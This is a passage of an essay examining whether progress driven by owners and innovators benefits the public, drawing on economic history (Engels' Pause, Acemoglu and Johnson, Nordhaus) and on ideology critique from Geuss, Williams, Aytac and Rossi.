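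Trump's tax cut came too late to be included in Hope and Limberg's data. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues later found that firms with an average-sized cut raised their investment by about 20 per cent compared with firms whose taxes hadn't changed. So the first step of the owners' argument can be true, at least for business taxes. But the evidence from all 18 countries suggests that cutting taxes on the rich doesn't reliably make a country grow faster, so "rocket fuel" is much too strong a description.

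### Whether somebody else would have done it

Even if owning the mills led people to invest, other owners might have done the same. Carnegie's fortune depended on a steelmaking process that Henry Bessemer patented in Britain in the 1850s. William Kelly, a Kentucky ironmaster, said he had found it independently, and the US Patent Office accepted his claim.

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases in which people independently invented or discovered the same thing at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the conditions for it are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* repeats their example of the steamboat. People had credited five different men with its "exclusive" invention. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on more recent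 cases, such as the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) pointed out that people had noticed this pattern repeatedly. As Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books*, Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas and argued that even when only one person makes a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it. His evidence was how much scientists worry about being first. This is a reasonable clue, but the theory is hard to refute if discoveries made by only one person also count in its favour.

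In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that a list of famous cases shows that independent discovery happens, but not how often. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. A study of researchers who work out protein structures found a similar rate, 2.9 per cent. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02 per cent.

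Clancy then estimates what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be more like 10 per cent, which would leave only a 12 per cent chance that it stayed undiscovered for 20 years. These figures are rough, but important problems do seem to attract more people. The protein group with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical one.

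Ideas are most likely to be lost when nobody can see their importance beforehand. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas that Americans largely neglected. One problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could solve it. Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

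If a founder says that everybody else thought his idea was worthless, and this is true, it is evidence that he was necessary to the progress. Someone who won a crowded race to make a better light bulb has a weaker claim.

Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, also gives the maser, the forerunner of the laser, as an example against inevitability. The science and technology behind it had been available for decades before Charles Townes combined them. But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working out the same idea in Moscow at about the same time, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1964. Something may have been missing in those earlier decades, perhaps the experience with microwaves that physicists gained from wartime radar.

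A person's work can have value even if someone else would eventually have done it. If a rival would have produced the same vaccine two years later, the inventor deserves credit for the lives it saved in those two years. That is a reason to reward him, but it would take a further argument to show that he should control the vaccine permanently.

### When particular people matter

Studies of inventors may not apply to founders, most of whom are better known for building a firm than for inventing anything. A firm needs someone to raise money, choose managers and keep going after a failure. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied how Norwegian firms fared after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs. A death is a fairly good natural experiment because it usually has little to do with how the business is doing. Becker and Hvide found large and lasting damage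 to the firms, including some that were no longer new.

This is good evidence that founders matter to their firms, but the public can often buy from other firms. Carnegie sold his company in 1901 to the group that formed US Steel. US Steel lost a good deal of its market share over the following decades, perhaps because it lacked his obsession with costs. But other American steelmakers took over that business, and the country's steel output kept growing.

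Losing an important person can even help a field progress. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, examines what happened after leading life scientists died young. Their collaborators published less, but outsiders moved into the field and wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited. The scientists had clearly influenced their fields, but partly by deterring outsiders from entering.

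For rulers, the best evidence comes from *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), in which Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from illness or accidents. They found that growth often changed after an autocrat died, but they found little effect when a democratic leader died. An autocrat who says his country's economy depends on him may therefore be right. But growth could rise or fall after the death, and in China it rose after Mao died.

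The steamboat shows how someone can help progress at first and hinder it later. John Fitch ran a passenger steamboat on the Delaware River in 1790, but he lost money and gave up. Robert Fulton and his partner Robert Livingston started a profitable service on the Hudson in 1807, succeeding where Fitch had failed. New York gave them the sole right to run steamboats in its waters, which may have made the risk worth taking. When the Supreme Court ended the monopoly in 1824, competitors entered the market, and there were soon far more boats.

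## Testing whether the public gains

Steamboats made travel on the Hudson faster and, once New York's monopoly had ended, cheaper. The crews of the sailing sloops that had carried passengers before were presumably worse off. Whether the steamboat served "the public" depends partly on how we weigh the crews' losses against the passengers' gains, and people who tell progress stories rarely explain how they did the weighing.

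A Glasgow weaver made the same complaint about two centuries ago, saying that economists cared more about "the aggregate accumulation of wealth and power" than about "the manner of its diffusion". The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes him in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024).

### Four meanings of "good for everyone"

Suppose a country consists of an owner, a clerk and a labourer, and can choose among three reforms.

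| | Owner's income | Clerk's income | Labourer's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 9 | 129 |
| Plan B | 70 | 22 | 11 | 103 |
| Plan C | 60 | 24 | 14 | 98 |

If serving the public means producing the largest total gain, Plan A is best. The labourer loses 1, but the owner gains 50 and could easily compensate him. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued that a change can count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Hicks later argued that if a country kept choosing the larger total, nearly everyone would probably end up better off, because people who lose from one change gain from another. Farrell doubts this. He argues that a new technology can determine who gets rich for a long time, and that the rich then have more say over what happens next, so the same people may keep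 winning.

A stricter standard requires everyone to gain. Economists call a change that helps some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Plans B and C pass, and Plan A fails. This is the most literal reading of "progress for all", but hardly any large change meets it. It also favours existing arrangements. For example, the abolition of slavery fails the test because slaveholders lost by it.

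John Rawls proposed another standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the difference principle, which holds that inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This favours Plan C, where the labourer gets 14. Rawls compares an arrangement with the available alternatives, not with the past, so an owner can't justify one by pointing out that labourers live better than their grandfathers did. He applied the principle to a society's basic institutions and ranked it below equal basic liberties, so a ruler can't use it to justify taking away political rights in return for higher wages. Critics object that it puts a tiny gain for the worst off ahead of a huge gain for everybody else. For example, it would choose Plan C over a plan that gave the clerk 60 and the labourer 13.

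Habermas asks whether an arrangement serves generalisable interests, meaning interests that everyone affected could agree on in a discussion free of threats and exclusion. The table isn't enough to answer this, because the labourer might accept Plan A if the owner paid him a pension, or refuse Plan C if it meant working nights. Such discussions seldom take place, so somebody has to guess what people would have agreed to. Carnegie guessed that even the poorest could be made to see the value of his libraries.

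It seems fair to hold someone who tells a story of progress to the standard their own words imply. A minister who promises a better life for every family has set a higher standard than one who promises growth, which requires only a larger total.

### Whether critics need an idea of progress

Anyone who denies that a change was progress seems to need some idea of what progress would have been. The American philosopher Amy Allen thinks critics in Habermas's tradition took theirs from a suspect account of European history. According to Alex Sager's (2017) review of her book *The End of Progress*, Habermas and Axel Honneth hold that European societies developed values such as human rights and democracy through a long process of moral learning. Allen objects that this account makes people elsewhere seem to be at an earlier stage, which is roughly how Mill classed the people of India.

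In an interview with Nisa Mackie, *The End of Progress and the Future of Critical Theory*, Allen distinguishes progress as a "fact", the belief that history has been an improvement leading up to "us", from progress as an imperative, the aim of making society better in future. She rejects the belief about history but keeps the aim. The philosopher Rainer Forst points out that anyone who wants to abandon the idea of progress must think that abandoning it would be an improvement. Allen replies that she can want this improvement without believing that history has been one.

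Sager finds much of Allen's argument convincing. But he notes that she tries to overcome a European bias by discussing mostly European philosophers, although postcolonial writers had already made many of the same criticisms. Another problem is that the aim of making progress can't be wholly separated from the claim that progress has happened. People who set out to reduce infant deaths need to be able to tell 20 years later whether they succeeded. Allen leaves room for modest judgements of this kind. She objects to treating one's own society as the point that history was heading for, and we can count infant deaths in Britain and India without assuming that.

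The Berlin philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defends more of the old idea in *Progress and Regression*. Katie Ebner-Landy explains in *Norm Smuggling* that Jaeggi sees a kind of bad faith in critics who have given up on progress but still complain that democracies are sliding backwards. For Jaeggi, progress is a way of changing, with no fixed destination. A society progresses when it learns from its problems and gets better at dealing with them, and it regresses when something blocks that learning. A drought that causes hunger is an ordinary problem. If droughts recur regularly and nobody builds a granary, the society also has a problem with how it solves problems.

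On her account, punishing people for reporting trouble counts against rulers even when they raise output. In China in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, officials who admitted to a poor harvest risked being denounced. The government kept taking grain based on inflated harvest figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

Critics have replied that Jaeggi can't tell learning from its opposite without some standard for judging the results. Most of her readers would say that twentieth-century societies learned that women deserve equal rights, but they would say so because they already believe it. A nationalist who wants to close the borders may also say that he has learned from experience. To deny that he has, Jaeggi must explain what is wrong with his conclusion, which means judging outcomes. The objection seems right, but she still considers whether the people harmed by a change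 can say so and get it put right, which income figures leave out.

### One machine, several outcomes

Most progress stories about technology rely on wages to spread the benefits. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the idea that better technology raises productivity and so benefits workers too. They accept that this often happens but deny that it happens automatically. A critical review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that many classic growth models have the bandwagon built in. In these models, a new technology increases what an extra worker can produce, so firms want more workers and bid up their pay.

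Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, while marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. A firm decides whether to hire based on marginal productivity. In *Daron Acemoglu on Technology, Inequality, and Power*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Acemoglu explains the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future. The factory employs only one man, who feeds a dog, and the dog keeps him away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but if the equipment became twice as good, the owner would still have no reason to hire a second man or pay the first one more.

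Suppose 100 workers in a mill make 1,000 units of cloth a week, which sell for £1 each. The workers earn £6 each, or £600 in total, which leaves £400 for the owners if we ignore the cost of cotton. Then the owners install a machine that lets 60 workers make 1,200 units. Output per worker doubles, from 10 units to 20. If pay and prices stay the same, total wages fall from £600 to £360, and the owners' income rises from £400 to £840 before they pay for the machine.

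If the machine costs £100 a week, the owners end up £340 better off and the 40 people who lost their jobs are £240 worse off between them. Together, the two groups are £100 better off. The owners could pay all 40 their old wages and still be better off, though nothing in the market makes them do it.

A more expensive machine could make the owners richer and the country poorer. The owners profit from any machine that costs less than £440 a week. But if the 40 workers find nothing else to do, the country gains only 200 units of cloth, worth £200, so a machine that costs £300 a week uses up more than it adds. If they all find other work worth £6 a week each, the country gains another £240, and any machine that is profitable for the owners also makes the country richer. Acemoglu and Johnson call machines that displace people without raising productivity much "so-so automation". An example is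 the self-checkout till, which passes the cashier's work to the customer.

Cheaper goods would spread the gain. If rival mills buy the same machine, they may undercut one another until the owners are back to earning £400 after paying for the machine. Cloth then sells for about 72p, and customers pay £340 a week less for the 1,200 units than at the old price. If the remaining workers spend a tenth of their wages on cloth, their cost of living falls by less than 3 per cent. Cheaper cloth is not much help to the 40 without wages.

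New tasks would help the workers more. Suppose the mill starts printing patterns and hires the 40 back at £6 each, and each adds £8 to the value of the cloth. Total wages return to £600, and the owners' profits rise further.

The outcome also depends on bargaining power. A union might win the remaining 60 workers a rise to £10, which restores total wages but leaves the other 40 with nothing. Or it might insist that the mill keep all 100 at the same weekly pay for three fifths of their old hours. Everyone then gains, although the mill may struggle if its competitors don't make the same agreement.

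| | Jobs | Total wages | Owners' income after paying for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | £600 | £400 |
| Machine, same pay and prices | 60 | £360 | £740 |
| Competition cuts the price to 72p | 60 | £360 | £400 |
| Mill adds pattern printing | 100 | £600 | £820 |
| Union wins £10 a week | 60 | £600 | £500 |
| Union wins shorter hours at the same pay | 100 | £600 | £500 |

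Every row after the first has the same machine, so we can learn very little about who gained from the fact that it doubled output per worker. That figure can even be misleading, because the mill that adds printing produces only £15.20 worth of cloth per worker, less than the £20 in the mill that simply dismissed 40 people.

Acemoglu and Johnson give historical examples of both kinds. In the American car industry, electrified factories made each extra worker more valuable, and strong unions then won workers a share of the gains. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1794 also raised productivity, but slaveholders took the gains and slavery intensified in the Deep South. In medieval Europe, Acemoglu told Carroll, lords who owned windmills stopped peasants from grinding grain by hand and set whatever fee they liked for using the mill.

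The evidence on modern machines is mixed. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent and reduced employment. Noah Smith's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, on his economics blog Noahpinion, lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which firms that bought robots went on to employ more people. These findings may be compatible. The Spanish study also found heavy job losses at firms that had not bought robots, presumably because they lost business to those that had. A manager may therefore be right that robots created jobs at his factory, even if they reduced employment across the country.

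### Who chooses the machine

Acemoglu and Johnson think that societies can choose between technology that replaces workers and technology that makes them more useful, and that the choice depends on whose vision of the future prevails. In *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, Fiona Scott Morton (2024) summarises their view as saying that governance, not competition, determines whether new technology benefits society. This somewhat understates the role of competition, since customers in the mill example gain £340 a week from it.

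They call the ability to make one's vision prevail the "power to persuade". Acemoglu admitted to Carroll that nobody really understands where it comes from, but he thinks that prestige, social connections and being included in decisions all matter. If trade union leaders were on television as often as the heads of technology companies, he says, people would think differently about working conditions. People who get rich from one technology also gain status, which gives them more influence over the next.

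Smith replies on Noahpinion that this definition of "power" is so broad that it explains nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson write that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. By that definition, every outcome is proof of power. Smith also can't see why winning an argument in a free society belongs in the same category as owning slaves. Beetham, who excludes persuasion from power, would probably agree with Smith that the word is being used too broadly.

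Farrell answers that some people are far more likely than others to get a hearing, and that this is an inequality of power even if nobody can prove it caused a particular result. His best evidence is a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended economics seminars at pleasant resorts, paid for by right-wing foundations. The judges' decisions changed measurably afterwards, and so did those of colleagues who hadn't gone. So money can buy influence over ideas, at least among judges. The study gives less support to the claim that rich technologists persuaded the public to accept the wrong machines.

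Smith also objects that the choice of technologies may not exist. He found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of its workers. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will create more work than they destroy. The telegraph, for instance, replaced messengers but employed operators, and it's hard to see how a committee could have predicted which effect would be larger. He would rather let firms invent what they like and then raise workers' share through wage subsidies and stronger bargaining rights. The Independent Institute adds that special interests could capture a government that tried to steer technology.

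Noble's history of machine tools, in which industry passed over the method that relied on skilled machinists, is better evidence of a choice than anything Smith found. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite the falling cost of solar and wind power as proof that governments and public pressure can redirect research. But a government can measure carbon dioxide much more easily than it can predict how a technology will affect jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, is closer to Smith's view than one might expect. It expects technology to raise workers' living standards if they regain their economic power, and thinks regaining that power matters more than the details of AI policy.

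### What British workers earned

Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the most important case because the early factory owners made their promises there and the workers' wages can be checked. Acemoglu told Carroll that the average worker's real income hardly rose for about 90 years after 1750, and that weavers' wages fell to about 30 per cent of their level before mechanised looms. Carnegie's father was among the last of these weavers.

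The economic historian Robert Allen named the worst of this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen finds that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. The rate of profit doubled. After mid-century, wages began to keep up with productivity.

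Allen's explanation partly supports the factory owners. New machines made capital more profitable, the owners invested much of the profit, and the resulting growth in capital eventually raised wages. The owners had predicted something close to this, without mentioning that wages might take two generations to rise.

Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, re-examined the question with newer data and found a much smaller gap between growth in wages and growth in output per worker. An earlier version, which Smith quotes on Noahpinion, has real wages rising by about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by about 16 per cent. Profits grew from about 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to about 31 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents, and labour's share changed little.

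Part of the difference comes from which prices are used to adjust wages. Cloth became much cheaper, so wages measured in the goods that workers made grew about as fast as productivity. But workers spent most of their money on things like food and rent, which had not become cheaper in the same way. For Crafts, productivity gains did raise wages, and the main problem was that productivity itself grew slowly, by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770.

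The choice of dates also matters. In other figures from Allen, real wages grew slightly faster than output per worker between 1760 and 1800. Wages then stayed flat until 1830, while output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year. A historian who starts in 1760 will therefore give a more favourable account of workers' gains than one who starts in 1800.

Most estimates of workers' annual earnings multiply a day's pay by an assumed number of working days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, used the pay of people hired by the year instead, and concluded that the usual method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. This supports the optimists' view, but Humphries and Weisdorf attribute the growth in incomes to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. A family that earns a fifth more by working a fifth longer has more to spend, but machines haven't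 raised what it earns per hour.

Wages might also have been lower without the factories. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, and some economists think the added competition for work and land explains most of the stagnation. But wages don't measure health or autonomy. Acemoglu puts life expectancy at birth in cities such as Manchester at about 30, because of pollution and epidemics, and a factory worker had far less control over his day than a weaver working at home.

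People disagree about why things improved after 1850. Acemoglu gives much of the credit to politics. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, collected some three million signatures in the 1840s, and the authorities jailed their leaders. But most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Wages had been rising for years by then, so these reforms can't have started the rise, though they may have kept it going. An earlier political change, Parliament's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, may have helped. The laws had kept bread expensive, and the campaign against them was led largely by manufacturers, who shared an interest with their workers here.

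Smith also points out that Chinese garment workers' pay rose sharply while they used descendants of the same machines, and that incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990 while the country concentrated on making clothes. Textile machinery evidently doesn't have to hold wages down for decades. Both countries could adopt technology that others had spent two centuries improving and sell to customers worldwide, so their productivity rose much faster than Britain's had.

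### What innovators keep

Even when workers get no pay rise, the public may gain as customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared the profits innovators made above a normal return on investment with the total benefit to society of higher productivity. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of that benefit between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy new products and patents expire, so prices fall and customers get most of the rest.

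This is probably the strongest evidence for the owners' story, because if innovators keep so little, their wealth is small compared with what everyone else receives. But 2.2 per cent is an average over the whole economy, and the owner of a lasting monopoly may keep far more. Productivity also grows because of public research and better schools, so innovators did not create all of the other 98 per cent. The estimate also stops in 2001, before companies like Google and Facebook became large.

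An innovator's share of the value he adds is larger if somebody else would soon have had the same idea. Suppose an invention is worth £100 a year to the public for 50 years, or £5,000 in total, and the inventor keeps 2 per cent, which is £100. If a rival would have invented it two years later, the inventor has added only £200 and kept half of it. So an innovator who quotes Nordhaus's figure on his own behalf also needs to show that he was hard to replace.

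Workers at innovative firms share in the profits, though unevenly. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Patrick Kline and co-authors, 2019) compared American firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. This is a better test than comparing firms with and without patents, because all of these firms had something they thought worth patenting. A valuable patent made a firm more productive, and about 30 cents of every extra dollar this generated went to workers as higher pay. Workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application gained about twice as much. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the earnings distribution, and pay for new recruits didn't change.

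Kline and co-authors think that firms share the money with senior staff because they are the most expensive to replace. In a mill, the experienced foreman would get a rise while the new weaver got the going rate. Judging whether the public gained would also require knowing what happened to workers at competing firms that lost customers to the patent holder, which the study doesn't measure.

### The long run

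The gains over two centuries are too large for any of these disputes to cancel. Global life expectancy at birth was about 30 years in 1800 and is now about 73. More than 40 per cent of children then died before the age of five, compared with about 4 per cent today. Income per person, adjusted for prices, is more than ten times what it was in the early nineteenth century. Even the poorest countries now have higher life expectancies than the richest had then.

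Progress on this scale easily passes the test of total gain. It also comes close to benefiting every country or every class, but it does not come close to benefiting every person. A handloom weaver who was 25 in 1815 would have been 60 when wages began to rise steadily in 1850, and his grandchildren's higher pay did not benefit him.

Long-run averages also don't show whether an arrangement is serving the public now. Acemoglu and Johnson show that the earnings of Americans with different levels of education rose together after the Second World War but have diverged over the past 40 years, with graduates far ahead of people who didn't finish high school. Smith replies on Noahpinion that American pay, including benefits, has largely kept pace with productivity. Both can be right, because the average includes high earners such as surgeons and chief executives. Someone who cares about the total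 will look at Smith's figures. A follower of Rawls will look at the people who left school early and ask whether they would have done better under another arrangement.

Higher incomes are also only part of the reason people live longer. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries in the 1930s and the 1960s and found that people in the later period lived much longer at the same level of income. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide increase in life expectancy between those decades, and attributed most of the rest to measures such as vaccines, antibiotics and insect control. Governments delivered many of these. Similarly, the town of Manchester began building a chain of reservoirs in the hills to its east in 1848, and its ratepayers, including the mill owners, paid for them.

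## Testing where the belief comes from

A weaver may believe that the mill has made her town prosperous because she remembers how poor the town used to be, or because she learned it at a school the mill owner pays for and reads it every week in his newspaper. The source of her belief doesn't change how prosperous the town is, but it does affect how much her belief counts as evidence, and whether the owner can fairly cite it as a sign that people accept his position.

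### What can be wrong with a belief

The division between epistemic, functional and genetic criticism comes from Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Geuss saw that it takes more explaining to show why a belief's function or origin counts against it than why its content does. If a story presents the owner's interest as everyone's, its content is mistaken. But a weaver might know that the owner was the first to tell the story and that it helps keep him in charge, and still think it is true.

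Geuss compared ideology with what Sigmund Freud called an illusion, a belief that people hold largely because they wish it were true. Freud's example, from 1927, was a girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her. He pointed out that a few such marriages had happened. So an illusion can turn out to be true, but the girl still has no good reason to expect a prince.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake, the fault of reflective endorsement. People make it when they believe something only because of social facts that are no reason to believe it, and would stop believing it if they knew about those facts. Suppose the weaver's only source is a schoolbook, and she finds out that the owner's clerk wrote it. If she then stops believing what it says, she had made this mistake. If she also remembered the old poverty, she could keep her belief, because she would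 have another reason for it.

Habermas applied the same idea to legitimacy. If, in a free and open discussion, people could not have formed or kept the belief that a ruler is rightful, then coercion or fraud must be sustaining it.

It is hard to know what people would do if they learned where one of their beliefs came from. A stubborn weaver might keep hers whatever she learned, and this would clear her of the fault even though her reasons were no better. In 1939 the philosopher Susan Stebbing wrote about "cherished beliefs", which are pleasant to hold. The people who most cherish a progress story may be the least likely to give it up.

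### Acceptance that doesn't count

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the first question in politics is how to secure order, safety and trust. For him, a state is legitimate only if its answer makes sense to the people who live under it. But a state can itself produce the acceptance it needs. *Political realism as ideology critique* (Prinz and Rossi, 2017) explains that Williams dealt with this through his critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification "does not count" if the coercive power being justified has produced it.

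Williams saw that the difficulty is deciding what "produced" means. Every modern state runs schools, and most teach children to think fairly well of the state. If any influence amounts to producing acceptance, no state has ever had acceptance that counts, but if only direct threats do, the principle excludes very little.

His solution was to start from what people believe now and imagine them learning, through a process of criticism, how they came to believe it. He thought both simpler methods fail. If we test people's beliefs only against their other beliefs, almost anything passes, and if we bring in standards from outside, we are just judging the society by our own standards.

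Prinz and Rossi object that Williams brings in moral standards anyway, because he calls a state that fails the test unjust. He also says the disadvantaged have an interest in "the most basic sense of freedom", which is not being in somebody else's power. Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, defends Williams on this point. He had tried elsewhere to show that freedom is a value people would keep even after learning its history, so Williams wasn't simply assuming it.

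### Judges in their own cause

In *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Aytac and Rossi (2023) try to criticize ideology without any moral standards. They start with a patriarchal society in which most people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". They think something is wrong with this belief if people keep holding it mainly because fathers teach it to their children, even if fathers are kind and the belief is true. The fathers are judging their own case, like a scholar who referees her own manuscript. She might be its best critic, but an editor would be reckless to rely on her report.

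Their general argument has five steps:

1. Group A has power over group B.
2. Group A develops a belief that makes this arrangement look rightful, though nobody need have planned it.
3. People tend to judge evidence in ways that suit their own group, so the belief is probably biased in A's favour.
4. A's power leads B to adopt the belief and protects it from challenge.
5. The belief helps to keep A in power, so A can go on spreading it.

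The third step relies on what psychologists call motivated reasoning. A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues shows how it can affect honest people. They gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, with one acting for the injured motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what a judge had awarded. Those acting for the motorcyclist guessed much higher than those acting for the driver, even though a close guess earned a bonus. About 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their sides afterwards.

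Workers reason this way too, and may overestimate what the mill could afford to pay them. Powerful people can spread their bias further and make it harder to correct, but Aytac and Rossi don't claim that the powerful are more biased than others.

The fifth step makes the justification circular. Some circular justifications are harmless. For example, we can't check our memory without relying on memory, but we have no particular reason to distrust it. Circularity becomes a problem when the source of the belief has a motive to get the answer wrong. Aytac and Rossi call power that justifies itself this way "self-justifying."

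The test has two conditions. A belief fails if a hierarchy of power explains why it is widespread and if its persistence helps to preserve the order that depends on that hierarchy. Evidence for either condition can be stronger or weaker, so the critic has to decide when there is enough. If a belief fails, people should stop using it to justify the order. They also have some reason to withdraw their support for the order, at least until somebody offers a better justification. But the order may still be good, because there may be other reasons for it.

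Aytac and Rossi apply the test to countries in the Middle East and North Africa where modern states rely on traditional family authority. In Turkey, President Erdoğan has presented himself as a father to the nation and protesters as unruly women and youngsters. Aytac and Rossi find two circles here. Fathers teach their children to respect fathers, and governments defend conservative family laws and then appeal to the values those laws support. They admit that they don't know how much of the respect for fathers is due to the state. If people would respect fathers just as much under another government, the second circle is weak.

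### A story the power companies paid for

American electricity shows how the two conditions apply to a progress story. In the 1920s private companies supplied most of the country's electricity, and some politicians wanted public ownership. The companies' trade body, the National Electric Light Association, argued that private enterprise had brought electric light to the public and would bring more if the government stayed out. In 1928 the Senate ordered an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission found that the industry had pressed publishers to change schoolbooks, paid professors, and supplied newspapers with ready-made articles.

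The companies certainly wanted this story to preserve their position, and it may well have helped. It is harder to say whether their power explains why people believed it, and the answer probably differs between claims. Between 1920 and 1930, the share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third to about two thirds. People who had just gotten electric light could tell from their own experience, without a schoolbook, that the companies had brought it.

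Few customers, however, had experience that could show whether public ownership would have worked as well, so on this they depended more on the professors and the newspapers. Ontario, just across the border, had a large public system, but in 1922 the association had published a report that compared it unfavourably with private companies.

In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity. The federal government began lending money for rural power lines, mostly to cooperatives that farmers had set up, and within 20 years more than nine farms in ten had electricity. The companies could fairly say that farms had been unprofitable to serve without cheap loans, but their claim that progress needed private ownership was wrong, at least for farms. Nobody could have known this in 1928 just from finding out who paid for the schoolbooks, though a careful reader could have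 seen that this was the claim to check with somebody else.

### How much a biased source is worth

*What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* (Rossi, 2025) explains more exactly what is wrong with a belief that comes from self-justifying power. It uses reliabilism, the theory that we are justified in believing something if we arrived at it by a process that usually leads to true beliefs. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock isn't justified, even if the clock happens to be right when she looks. Rossi prefers a version that also requires the believer to have evidence. He thinks that people under a powerful group often meet neither requirement, because the group's reasoning is unreliable and its power keeps better evidence from them.

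Motivated reasoning is only one way this can happen. Rossi also mentions secrecy, pressure to conform, and communities where people hear only from those who agree with them. An owner who judged the evidence perfectly could still mislead the town by keeping his accounts private.

A made-up example shows how much the source matters. Suppose 50 of 100 mill towns are more prosperous because of their mills. Nearly every owner says his mill made its town more prosperous, whether or not it did. Independent inspectors also make mistakes, but far fewer.

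| | Says so where it is true | Says so where it is false | Share of these statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 48 of 93 (52%) |
| Inspectors | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Before hearing from anyone, a visitor to one of these towns should put the chance that the mill has helped at 50 per cent. The owner's word should raise it to 52 per cent, and an inspector's to 90. If the visitor mistakes the owner for an inspector and then discovers the mistake, she should lower her estimate from 90 per cent to 52. She shouldn't lower it to zero, because the owner would also say the mill had helped if it really had.

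This is about as much as a belief's origin can show by itself. Learning that a source is biased can cancel the support it seemed to give, but we still have our other evidence. If wage records already suggest that the mill has helped, we should still think so.

### Bad origins and good reasons

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experiments.

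Aytac and Rossi reply that they criticise the way a society comes to hold a belief, not the belief's content. One person may support absolute monarchy because he learned to as a child, and another because Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* persuaded her. A critic who exposes the childhood training takes away his reason but not hers. This answers the objection as long as the critic doesn't conclude from this that the monarchy is bad.

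The philosopher Rebecca Clark sees a dilemma in this test. If one good reason is enough for a belief to pass, almost any belief will pass, because somebody can usually think of one. If one bad reason is enough for it to fail, people will have to give up many true beliefs that they also hold for good reasons. Rossi replies that the test is for beliefs that are widespread in actual societies. A good argument that a few philosophers know doesn't explain why millions of people believe something. He also doubts that many popular justifications of power rest on dozens of good reasons and a single bad one.

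He may be right about patriarchy, but people are more likely to believe a progress story for a mixture of good and poor reasons. The customers with new electric lamps had a good reason to believe part of the industry's story and a poor reason to believe the rest. So it seems better to test the belief in each claim separately.

### Teachers and scientists

Aytac and Rossi argue that the test does not condemn mathematics lessons, even though teachers have power over their pupils and spread beliefs among them. A good teacher shows how to prove Pythagoras's theorem, and pupils who believe it only because she said so haven't really understood it. The theorem also isn't about whether teachers should be in charge, whereas in the cases that worry Aytac and Rossi, the powerful group is teaching people that it ought to have power.

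Patients can't check most of what a doctor knows, but they can compare the results of medicine with those of faith healing or homeopathy. This gives their trust some support besides doctors' authority.

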